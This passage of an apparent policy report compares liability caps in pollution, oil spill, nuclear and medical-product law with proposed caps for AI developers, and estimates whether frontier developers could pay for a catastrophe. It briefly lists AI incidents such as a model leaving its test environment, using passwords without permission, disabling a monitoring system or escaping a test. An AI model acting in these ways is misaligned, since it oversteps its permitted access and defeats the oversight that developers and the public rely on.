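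Executives' pay seems to have mattered too. The increase came from companies whose top executives earned more when the share price became more volatile, as holders of stock options do. Executives with little such pay did not respond measurably. Options give an executive some of the same incentives that limited liability gives shareholders. AI developers often pay their leaders and staff in shares or options, so the form of that pay could affect how they respond to a liability cap. But the two groups of companies also differed in other ways, so pay may not be the cause.

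Part of the effect may have come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had less reason to sue a nearly bankrupt subsidiary once the agency could no longer collect from the parent. A plant that expected fewer lawsuits might pollute more. Whether the effect came from the government or the companies may not matter much to a legislature, because a cap on an AI developer's liability would also make victims and their lawyers less willing to sue.

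The increase may have been small because another federal law still regulated how operating plants handled their waste. A company can save more by cutting precautions when regulators check less of what it does, and no regulator yet checks AI development as closely as American regulators check toxic waste. A similar change in liability could therefore have a larger effect on AI developers, unless they have stronger reasons of their own to avoid a catastrophe.

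### When cleanup duties survive bankruptcy

Bankruptcy can limit what a polluter pays even when no parent company is involved. A company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 can usually shed part of its old debts, and some courts had treated cleanup orders as such debts. This benefited lenders, because money the company did not spend on cleanup was available to repay them.

*Apex Oil* changed how bankruptcy affects one kind of duty to clean up pollution. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and the government later sued its successor over a site polluted before the filing. In July 2008, a federal court in Illinois ordered the successor to clean up the site. The court held that bankruptcy had not removed this duty, because the law behind the order let the government demand a cleanup but not money, so the duty was not a debt. The Seventh Circuit appeals court agreed in 2009.

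Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, found that companies operating only in that circuit cut their onsite toxic releases by 12 to 30 percent after the ruling, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. They did this by disposing of their waste more safely. Many lenders also added stricter terms on toxic waste to their loans, because cleanup costs could now reduce what they were repaid.

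The lenders' response matters because lenders can watch a borrower before any harm occurs. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022), a study of 563 companies from 2004 to 2012, found further signs of lenders' influence. After the ruling, lenders charged more to heavy polluters that were close to bankruptcy, and rating agencies lowered those companies' bond ratings. The same companies then did more to prevent pollution and released less of the waste that the ruling covered. Companies far from bankruptcy did not change in this way.

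The ruling came seven weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so lenders in the autumn of 2008 had many other reasons to raise weak companies' borrowing costs. To account for this, Chen and colleagues compared weak companies that polluted heavily with weak companies that polluted less than others in their industry. The evidence on emissions is more persuasive, because the companies did not cut their releases of chemicals that the ruling did not cover. A slump in production should have reduced releases of covered and uncovered chemicals alike.

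It is less clear whether the ruling affected the whole country. Chen and colleagues found that the share and bond prices of affected companies fell nationwide, and note that the Justice Department quickly stressed the ruling's national importance. Starks, discussing the research, questioned the use of more than 700 companies when the ruling strictly applied only to the 55 in the Seventh Circuit. If the effect was national, Ohlrogge's comparison companies also became more careful, so his estimate is too low. Otherwise, something else must explain the results of Chen and colleagues.

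They also describe an earlier study, Bellon (2021), with a similar finding. A 1996 law narrowed the circumstances in which secured lenders in the southeastern states of the Eleventh Circuit had to pay for a borrower's pollution. Pollution and rule violations then rose, and companies did less to prevent pollution. Lenders appear to have made borrowers more careful when they might have to pay themselves, and to have stopped when that risk fell.

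Ohlrogge's second study followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt, all with discharges into rivers and lakes regulated under the Clean Water Act. As they approached bankruptcy, they exceeded their pollution limits 50 percent more often, and serious violations rose by 80 percent. After they filed, pollution fell back to its earlier level and usually stayed there, according to NYU Law.

Shareholders of a company about to fail have little left to lose, so they may be willing to risk a fine. After it files for bankruptcy, control shifts towards creditors, who still expect to recover some of their money. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a company running out of cash may be unable to repair its equipment, and bankruptcy can give it new money and a pause on old debts. The study of river pollution cannot easily separate these explanations, just as researchers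 have struggled to separate homeowners who chose not to pay from those who could not.

A developer near failure might cut its safety team because its owners have nothing to lose or because it cannot pay the salaries. In the first case, exposing the owners to greater losses might stop the cuts. In the second, a larger potential judgment would not help, and only new funding or an order to stop the developer's riskiest work would reduce the danger.

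### Earlier comparisons of small and large firms

If small companies can avoid paying for accidents, they should have a cost advantage in dangerous industries, and those industries should attract more of them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this happened in the United States in the 1970s. According to Boomhower's summary, they found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew as courts enforced liability more aggressively for slow-acting dangers, such as exposure to carcinogens at work. A large company facing such claims could reduce its liability by leaving the dangerous work to smaller firms.

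Alberini and Austin (2002) compared toxic releases in states that applied strict liability with those in states that required proof of negligence. Accidents were less likely under strict liability, except among the smallest firms. That exception fits Shavell's model, in which strict liability gives an injurer who cannot pay little reason to be careful.

Factors other than liability could explain the results of both studies more easily than they could explain the Texas results. Small firms may be less experienced as well as poorer, so their accidents do not prove that they expected to avoid paying. States that adopt strict liability may already take pollution more seriously. Other economic changes in the 1970s could have favoured small firms. The older studies are consistent with the judgment-proof problem, but the Texas law and the *Bestfoods* ruling are better tests of it because each changed,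 on a known date, what firms stood to lose.

### How AI developers compare with polluters

The polluting firms in these studies behaved differently when the possible damage exceeded what they could pay. In Texas, a driller's size mattered mainly because it determined whether the driller could pay. An AI developer worth $500 billion is far larger than any of the drillers and, like a large driller, could pay if its model caused $10 billion of harm. If the harm were $2 trillion, the developer would be in the same position as a small driller that could not pay.

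A developer that moved its riskiest experiments into a subsidiary with little money would gain the kind of protection that *Bestfoods* strengthened. The subsidiary could become more dangerous without behaving recklessly, as the chemical plants did when they kept producing as before but made fewer improvements to their equipment.

Outsiders would struggle to detect similar savings at an AI developer. A developer could keep its published safety policy and incident forms, which are cheap, while running fewer dangerous-capability tests or giving the staff who monitor its models less computing power. The evidence from the chemical plants suggests it would cut the expensive precautions first.

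The main weakness of the comparison is that the AI harms that matter most are rare. Texas had thousands of producers, and its regulator recorded enough violations for Boomhower to compare one group of firms with another. Suppose ten frontier developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a new liability law halved that risk. On average, catastrophes would go from one every ten years to one every twenty. Researchers who compared the ten years before the law with the ten years after would have a 22 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in either period, and even one or two would give them almost no evidence of whether the law had worked.

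Most of the harms in the pollution studies were also close to certain. A driller that walked away from an unplugged well knew that someone would have to pay to plug it. That is closer to a homeowner's decision to default than to an AI developer's decision about a small chance of disaster. Blowouts are a better comparison, because a driller that takes less care will usually avoid one but will occasionally cause enormous damage. But the Texas evidence is weakest on blowouts, because Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms.

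People can more easily misjudge the danger of rare harms. A plant manager can measure how many pounds of solvent go into a landfill and can estimate cleanup costs from thousands of earlier cleanups. An AI executive has no such record, so a change in liability might not change precautions much, even if the executive cared a great deal about the money. Uncertainty could also make a cautious executive more careful than the expected loss would justify. The pollution studies cannot show which response would be more common.

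Researchers could measure smaller failures instead, as Boomhower did with rule violations. For AI developers, these might include a model leaving its test environment, using passwords without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Such events are frequent enough to count, but the counts would be useful only if developers reported consistently. The EPA can penalize a plant for a false report, whereas AI developers have had much more freedom over what they disclose. California, for example, has accused OpenAI of not disclosing incidents. If a new law exposed developers to larger judgments, they might report fewer incidents for fear of lawsuits, and researchers could mistake the drop in reports for greater safety.

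## Have caps with exceptions made hazardous industries more careful?

Several industries already have liability limits with exceptions, like those some AI bills propose for developers. Oil tankers and American nuclear plants have become much safer since legislatures set these limits. But governments tightened safety rules over the same years, and the cap did not change what the companies paid in the worst American oil spill or the worst American nuclear accident. We can therefore learn more from these industries about how exceptions work in court than about whether they prevent accidents.

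| Law | Most the company owes | What cancels the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act, offshore wells | $167.8 million in damages, plus all cleanup costs | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breach of a federal safety rule, failure to report or cooperate |
| Price-Anderson Act, large nuclear plants | About $16.3 billion, shared across the industry | Nothing |
| US Limitation of Liability Act, ships | Value of the ship after the accident, plus freight still due | Fault that the owner knew about or should have known about |
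| 1976 international shipping convention | A sum based on the ship's size | The owner's personal intent, or recklessness while knowing that the loss would probably follow |
| PREP Act, emergency medical products | Nothing | Wilful misconduct |
| Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, implant materials | Nothing | Making or selling the implant, or supplying material that fails the buyer's specifications |

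### What cancels the cap on oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Under the act, the company responsible for a spill must pay for the cleanup and for other people's losses, even if nobody proves fault. The act caps these payments, but at much higher levels than the law it replaced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*.

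For an offshore well, the cap applies only to damages, such as fishermen's lost income. The company must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, so it always saves money by stopping a leak sooner. Congress set the cap at $75 million. In 2023, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised it from $137.7 million to $167.8 million to account for inflation. That was the largest increase it could make without new legislation, according to JPT's *BOEM Raises Liability for Oil Spills From Offshore Facilities*.

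Under the U.S. Code, a company loses the cap if the spill resulted from "gross negligence or willful misconduct" or from a violation of a federal "safety, construction, or operating regulation." Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. The acts of employees and contractors count against the company, so it can't keep the cap by hiring someone else to run the rig.

Some triggers concern what the company does after the spill. The company loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses reasonable help with the cleanup, or disobeys certain government orders without good cause. Nobody has to prove that its silence or refusal made the spill worse. This gives a company that has just had an accident a strong reason to be open about it.

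The exception for breaking safety rules turned out to be hard to interpret. One federal regulation required companies to cement their wells so that fluids could not escape into the sea. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government argued that the cap did not apply because the escape of oil showed that the company had broken this rule. Judge Carl Barbier rejected the argument in 2012 because it would have turned the rule into a ban on spills. He changed his mind after a trial taught him more about cementing, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) held that breaking the rule could cancel the cap and that a breach had helped to cause the blowout.

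On that reading, the cap would rarely apply to a blowout in which oil escaped past the cement. The trigger resembles the insolvency trigger in *Cherryland*, except that a driller controls how it cements its wells.

Ordinary carelessness doesn't cancel the cap. The Environmental Law Reporter's *National Shipping Corp. of Saudi Arabia v. Moran Trade Co. of Delaware* (1997) describes a spill caused by a tugboat captain who lost control during a manoeuvre. The courts found the tug's owner negligent but limited what it owed to $500,000. The cap also applied after the tanker *Athos I* struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River in 2004. The cleanup cost $133 million. Under the act, the shipowner paid about $45 million of that, and a federal fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, repaid the other $88 million.

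So the cap does limit what the responsible company pays in some middle-sized spills, and oil companies as a group pay much of the rest through the tax. No one appears to have published a count of how often claimants tried to break the cap and succeeded. Court cases would be a poor guide to the success rate, because companies with weak defences tend to settle.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had leased the site and directed the work, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The cap on damages was still $75 million at the time.

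In a court filing that October, BP (2010) waived the cap, denied any gross negligence, and noted that it had already paid claims many times over the limit. Under pressure from the Obama administration, it had also set up a $20 billion compensation fund, according to Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010). In 2015 BP agreed to pay about $20 billion more to the federal government, five states and hundreds of local governments. By 2018 it put the total cost of the disaster at around $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap. BP is still paying the settlement, including $1.2 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief in MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

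BP had good reasons to waive the cap. To keep it, BP would have had to argue that neither it nor any of its contractors had broken a safety rule that caused the spill, and it might well have lost. It also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. Investors had valued BP at more than $180 billion before the explosion, so it had a lot of future business to protect and enough money to pay. A small driller with one or two wells would have had neither the future business nor the money. BP's waiver is weak evidence that companies in general won't use a cap.

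The court's 2014 ruling put 67 percent of the fault on BP, 30 percent on Transocean and 3 percent on Halliburton. It found BP grossly negligent, but BP had waived the cap, so the finding mattered mainly for fines. Gross negligence raises the Clean Water Act's maximum fine per barrel spilled to about four times the usual amount. The finding could have raised what BP owed to $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014). The court later found that less oil had escaped than the government claimed, and BP settled the fines for $5.5 billion as part of the 2015 agreement.

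The threat of losing the cap did not prevent this blowout, though one accident can't show how many others the threat has prevented. The court's findings suggest that the threat may not have influenced the people who made the key decisions. Before the blowout, a BP team leader in Houston decided to use 6 centralizers instead of 21. These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. He also skipped a test of the finished cement. To save money, BP filled part of the well with leftover material during a critical pressure test, and the material caused a false reading. The people who made these choices were thinking about the cost of one well, and none of them would have had to pay $65 billion.

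A legislature writing a recklessness exception therefore has to decide whose recklessness counts. The judge thought BP's conduct deserved punitive damages, but the appeals court for his region allowed them only if the misconduct came from company policy or involved a senior official. The engineer and rig supervisor at fault were too junior, so BP owed none. The Clean Water Act had no such requirement, so the same two men's conduct exposed BP to the higher fines. Congress had also dropped the requirement from the oil spill cap in 1990, and one member explained that this would make the cap much easier to break. The staff who run a dangerous test at an AI company will often be as junior as BP's were, so a law that counts only executives' recklessness could miss most reckless acts.

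After its Deepwater Horizon rig sank in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Transocean tried to limit its liability under the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. The Act caps a shipowner's liability at the ship's value after the accident, plus any freight payments still due. Because the rig had sunk, Transocean proposed a limit of about $27 million. Once victims prove negligence, the owner keeps this limit only if it proves that the fault lay outside its "privity or knowledge", meaning that its managers neither knew of the problem nor should have known.

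Transocean failed to prove this. Its managers knew that crews lacked training on the diverter, a device that can send escaping gas overboard, and the company had neglected maintenance on the equipment meant to seal the well. The court denied the limit even though it found Transocean negligent rather than reckless. Because the rule covers what managers should have known, a company can't keep its cap by having them avoid learning about problems.

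Researchers can't use the spill to test what a higher cap would do, because Congress never passed its members' proposals to raise the cap to $10 billion or remove it. The government did rewrite its drilling safety rules and reorganize the agency that enforced them, so any later improvement in safety could be due to those changes, to companies seeing what BP paid, or to both.

### Tankers became safer under strong and weak exceptions

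Tanker owners in most other countries have a liability limit that is much harder to lose than Transocean's was. The 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims removes the limit only if the owner personally intended the loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". A similar convention covers oil spills from tankers and caps the owner's liability at about 90 million Special Drawing Rights (a unit based on several currencies), or more than $120 million. The United States belongs to neither convention.

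A captain's recklessness doesn't count as the owner's, and the victims have to prove what the owner knew. Governments accepted this in return for higher limits, because insurers would cover larger sums if courts could rarely exceed them. The exception is so narrow that it deters hardly anything short of fraud. English courts did not exceed the 1976 limit until 2016, in a case over the cargo ship *Atlantik Confidence*, whose owner had arranged for the crew to sink it.

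Tanker safety nevertheless improved around the world. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, which advises shipowners on spills, counts about 25 large tanker spills a year in the 1970s and about 2 a year in the 2010s. Spills fell both in waters where courts almost never lift the liability limit and in American waters, where gross negligence or breaking a safety rule is enough to lift it.

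The comparison is imperfect because the same tankers visit both American and foreign ports, so improving a ship for one improves it for all. Still, a weak exception plainly did not stop the improvement. Direct regulation is a more likely cause. The Oil Pollution Act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision might tear the outer hull without releasing the oil, and an international agreement soon required them in most of the world. Port inspections and satellite navigation also improved. Tougher liability could still have helped by encouraging oil companies to reject badly run ships, but this effect can't be separated from that of better hulls using the spill counts.

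### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build nuclear plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the act's liability limits as crucial to starting the industry. The act caps what a plant's owner owes and also arranges for money to be available to pay damages.

The owner of each nuclear plant site must buy $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the coverage. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, writes all of these policies.

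If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. The 95 reactors in the scheme in 2025 could together supply about $15 billion. If that isn't enough, a 5 percent surcharge can bring the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the owners' full share would take almost seven years. Beyond $16.3 billion, victims would depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't specified where the money would come from.

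After a severe release of radiation, a nuclear plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't need to prove carelessness. The owner also takes on everyone else's liability, including the reactor builder's. Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the developer alone should be liable for an AI catastrophe too. He says that making one company liable reduces lawsuits and lets insurers offer more cover, because they don't risk paying for the same accident under several policies.

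The cap on a commercial nuclear plant owner's liability applies no matter how recklessly the owner acts. Punitive damages are a partial substitute for an exception to the cap. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not prevent a jury from awarding them against the nuclear fuel maker Kerr-McGee. Congress responded in 1988 by barring punitive damages against anyone whose liability the federal government has agreed to pay. This bar probably does not protect owners of large commercial reactors, because their liability is covered by insurance and contributions from other reactor owners instead of federal money.

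The government covers the entire liability of the contractors who run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion. To make up for that protection, the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and staff and directors who "knowingly and willfully" break safety rules can be prosecuted. Both penalties can apply even if no accident has happened.

Claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the insurance on the plant. The worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, out of $140 million available. Insurance staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses. This is good evidence that the scheme can pay small claims quickly, but it doesn't show how the scheme would handle a disaster like the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, which caused more than $90 billion in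 damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Fukushima also suggests that unlimited liability may not be enough to make a company careful. Japanese law placed no cap on what the plant's owner, TEPCO, would owe. The company nevertheless put off building stronger defences after a 2008 internal study estimated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. TEPCO couldn't pay for the disaster without government support. This fits Shavell's model, though TEPCO's managers may not have believed the estimate.

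### Why American nuclear plants became safer

After Three Mile Island, unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 Congress raised the most each reactor could owe for an accident at another plant from $5 million to $63 million. The higher maximum cannot explain most of the improvement, because shutdowns were already falling quickly by then and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant.

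The payments by themselves could do little to make owners more careful. Suppose an upgrade costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It saves the public $5 million a year on average. The owner of a single reactor would save about $8,300 a year on its share of the industry payment, and another $25,000 if its insurer lowered the premium by the full drop in expected payouts. The lower risk of losing a $5 billion plant would be worth about $250,000 a year. These savings total less than $300,000 a year, so the owner would not buy the upgrade unless a regulator required it.

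The owners of all 95 reactors together would save almost $790,000 in shared payments. That gives them a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for an accident at another's plant. They would also suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, as Three Mile Island did. In 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and passes on good practice. Owners have to join INPO if they want the industry's mutual insurer to cover damage to their own plants.

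Trout credits INPO and the insurers with much of the industry's safety. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their findings with the owners. Trout expects insurers to do the same for AI, because they can't price a very rare disaster from past claims and have to study how it might happen. He also notes that a single insurance pool doesn't have to worry about competitors copying its research. INPO also has strong powers. When one electricity company ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

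This is evidence that insurers and industry bodies can influence safety, but it doesn't measure how much they did, because INPO, the government and the insurers all inspected the same plants in the same years. Trout himself regards insurance as an addition to regulation. Only the role of an exception is clear. Price-Anderson has none, so plants became safer without one.

Trout also argues that raising AI developers' cap far above $200 billion would probably not make them more careful and would only lead them to do less. He gives no measurement of this, and the nuclear record can't test it because the American nuclear cap is less than a tenth as high. If the activity is releasing a dangerous model, though, doing less of it may be what is needed to limit catastrophic risk.

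AI developers also stand to lose less of their own property in a catastrophe than nuclear operators do. A meltdown harms the operator first. The cleanup inside the Three Mile Island plant cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and legal costs, and the owner lost a nearly new reactor. If a criminal used a model to start an epidemic, the developer's data centres would be undamaged. Developers would therefore have less private reason to be careful than nuclear operators had, and regulation or liability would have to supply more of the incentive.

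### Immunity for emergency medical products

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 goes further than a cap. When the US health secretary issues a declaration about a threat such as a pandemic, companies that make, test or distribute the listed vaccines, drugs and equipment owe nothing for the injuries these products cause. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

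Congress made this exception very hard to use. The company must have acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", without justification, and despite an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh the benefit. The victim must prove all this with stronger evidence than an ordinary civil case requires. If federal health law already regulates the act, a manufacturer's conduct doesn't count as wilful misconduct unless the government has taken enforcement action against it, so the regulator decides whether many victims can sue.

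People with serious injuries can apply to a federal compensation programme instead. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and had paid only a few dozen. No plaintiff appears to have won a wilful misconduct case over one of these products.

An exception that almost nobody can use gives companies almost no extra reason to be careful, so other pressures must have kept the products safe. Vaccine makers still had to run large trials and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they had reputations to protect in their other businesses. Nobody can tell from the number of injuries during the pandemic how immunity affected safety, because every maker had it. The act's supporters mainly wanted companies to supply the products. They had a precedent in 1976, when insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine and the makers would not release it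 until Congress agreed that people would sue the government instead.

### When lawsuits drove suppliers away

The best measurement of how liability can affect innovation comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, studied what happened after Vitek, whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt in 1990. Because Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone makers faced similar suits over breast implants.

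Sales to implant makers were only a small part of the chemical companies' business, so the lawsuits could cost the companies far more than they earned from those sales. Many stopped selling to implant makers, including makers of heart valves and other devices not involved in the lawsuits. These makers then struggled to find materials.

Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. A general loss of confidence in implants doesn't easily explain this, because foreign inventors, who could buy from suppliers outside the United States, did not cut back in the same way. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk implants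 also fell. The drop in patenting affected valuable and minor patents alike, though the six largest device companies cut back less than most. The suppliers patented new polymers at the same rate as before.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. Under the Act, a supplier of raw materials is liable for a faulty implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material didn't meet the buyer's specifications. These conditions are easy to check, and a supplier can avoid them all. Court-made law had already protected most suppliers, according to Mondaq, yet they had left the market. Plaintiffs had sued them even when the material was not to blame, because they were the "deepest pockets" in the supply chain, as the law firm Keller and Heckman puts it. The suppliers evidently feared the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit as much as losing one.

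Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as a sign, but not proof, that the act worked, since they didn't set out to measure its effect. They estimate that the lost devices had cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not subtract the benefit of avoiding unsafe implants.

Liability doesn't usually reduce innovation this much. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies that found the opposite. Large American companies that paid more for liability insurance in the 1980s also spent more on research, and medical device patents fell in states after they reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Companies and doctors worried about lawsuits have a reason to want safer products, and inventors respond to that demand. Galasso and Luo later found, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, that lawsuits led medical device companies to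 launch fewer new products of the kind in dispute but did not reduce their launches of other products or their patenting.

Implants were unusual because the lawsuits fell on suppliers that had little to gain from the product and could easily leave the market. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could have the same problem, since many start-ups build on inputs from a few large companies. Suppose a developer earned $1 million a year from a start-up that used its model to advise hospitals, and feared a $500 million lawsuit if the start-up failed and could not pay. The developer would probably stop serving hospitals. A law modelled on the Biomaterials Act could protect the developer when the start-up's own design caused the harm.

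That protection would make little sense for the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most. If a model escapes from a test or helps someone make a pathogen, the developer is in the position of the company that designed the implant, not the company that sold the plastic. It also cannot give up its models as easily as DuPont gave up a minor market, because they are its main business. Heavy liability would more likely lead it to keep a few dangerous abilities, such as detailed help with virology, out of its public models. Medical researchers would lose a useful tool, and patent counts could reflect some of that loss, but they would not show whether the decision had prevented an epidemic.

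## Could AI developers pay for a catastrophe, and what would make them able to?

The richest companies building frontier AI could pay for a $20 billion accident from their own assets, but no company could pay for one that cost as much as the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay much less than their valuations suggest, because those valuations assume that the business survives. Lawyers and insurance specialists have proposed several ways to make more money available to pay victims. Most would raise little compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and the rest require someone to estimate a risk that nobody has measured.

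### Who could absorb a $20 billion judgment

In December 2025 Trout asked which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is about the most commercial insurance any company can buy, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI, so it could gain from some of his recommendations, though it did not fund the research.

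Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets (what a company owns minus what it owes) of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups could not pay. Mistral had annualized revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Most of what such companies own is algorithms, brand and the knowledge of their staff, which victims could not easily sell. California law also lets employees leave for a competitor at any time.

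OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and, by one report, lost about $5 billion. Trout thought it would not have $20 billion in cash and might have to raise the money from investors, who might instead rush to sell their shares. He was more confident about xAI, despite its tiny revenue, because Elon Musk backed it and it ran a supercomputer with about $4 billion worth of chips. But Musk would not have to pay xAI's debts, and Trout was not sure the company owned the chips.

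By late 2026 these companies were much bigger. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It also expects to spend more cash than it takes in, by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. A $20 billion judgment would equal about five months of the 2026 shortfall.

OpenAI's recent fundraising is a rough test of whether investors would supply money to compensate victims. The company has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it has had to give investors more time. Investors who hesitate to put $20 billion into growth would probably be less willing to put it into compensation. Borrowing would also be expensive, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. Victims also can't rely on the company's forecasts. *OpenAI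 Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Anthropic is better able to pay. In the third quarter it had $17.0 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), though the Financial Times puts the sum at more than $100 billion. Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment out of that money if it hasn't spent it yet, but it has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power.

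xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Victims of an xAI model could reach that money only if SpaceX itself were liable. If a subsidiary had done the dangerous work, *Bestfoods* suggests how hard it could be to make the parent pay.

### Why a high valuation may not help victims

A company's market value is mostly what investors think its future profits are worth. A developer can't pay victims with profits it hasn't earned yet, so it would have to sell new shares or borrow. Both depend on investors still expecting those profits after the accident.

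Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion causes $100 billion of harm. If the business kept its value, the developer could raise the money for damages by selling new shares amounting to 7 percent of the company. But customers might cancel contracts, and regulators might order the developer to withdraw its models. If this cut the value of the business to $140 billion, before counting the damages, new investors would want 71 percent of the company for their $100 billion. If it cut the value to $70 billion, nobody would invest the $100 billion, and the developer would go bankrupt.

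AI valuations can also fall sharply without an accident. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two weeks later it was worth $1.4 trillion.

In a bankruptcy, victims would share what was left with other creditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow to fund their growth, and secured lenders would collect before the victims. Suppliers of computing power could also claim for broken contracts. If the developer had $60 billion left after repaying secured lenders, and victims and suppliers each claimed $100 billion, the victims would get $30 billion. Suppliers could normally reduce their losses by renting the computers to someone else, but that would be difficult if the disaster had hurt the whole industry.

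Owners who could lose a $1.4 trillion company would still have a strong reason to be careful, even though very little of what they lost would reach the victims. They would lose much less if nobody could trace the harm to their model, as might happen when a criminal uses several chatbots to plan an attack.

The table compares harms of different sizes with what the developers could probably pay, assuming that a court held them liable.

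| Harm | For comparison | Who could probably pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was $1.5 billion | All the large developers, but not small start-ups |
| $20 billion | Five months of OpenAI's cash shortfall | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon; Anthropic while it holds enough cash; OpenAI if investors kept funding it |
| $100 billion | Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage | Probably the four largest companies, by borrowing and selling assets; OpenAI and Anthropic only if most of their value survived |
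| $16 trillion | One estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States | Nobody |

The Katrina and COVID-19 figures come from Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). The pandemic cost about 15 times the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at $1.1 trillion.

### Is a lack of money the main problem?

Trout argued in an earlier paper that developers take too little care mainly because of the judgment-proof problem. To his surprise, he later concluded that other pressures matter more. Developers attract customers by stopping models from inventing facts, but not by preventing rare disasters. A start-up losing billions has more reason to fear falling behind its rivals this year than a lawsuit it may never face. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can copy the results. He thinks founders' overconfidence and the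 industry's shared reputation matter too.

He cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers neglect rare disasters, but they would also neglect them if they lacked the money to pay for the damage.

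His other argument is a thought experiment. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. That is only a hunch, and the result also depends on the amounts he chose. Even Alphabet would not have enough money to pay a $2 trillion judgment.

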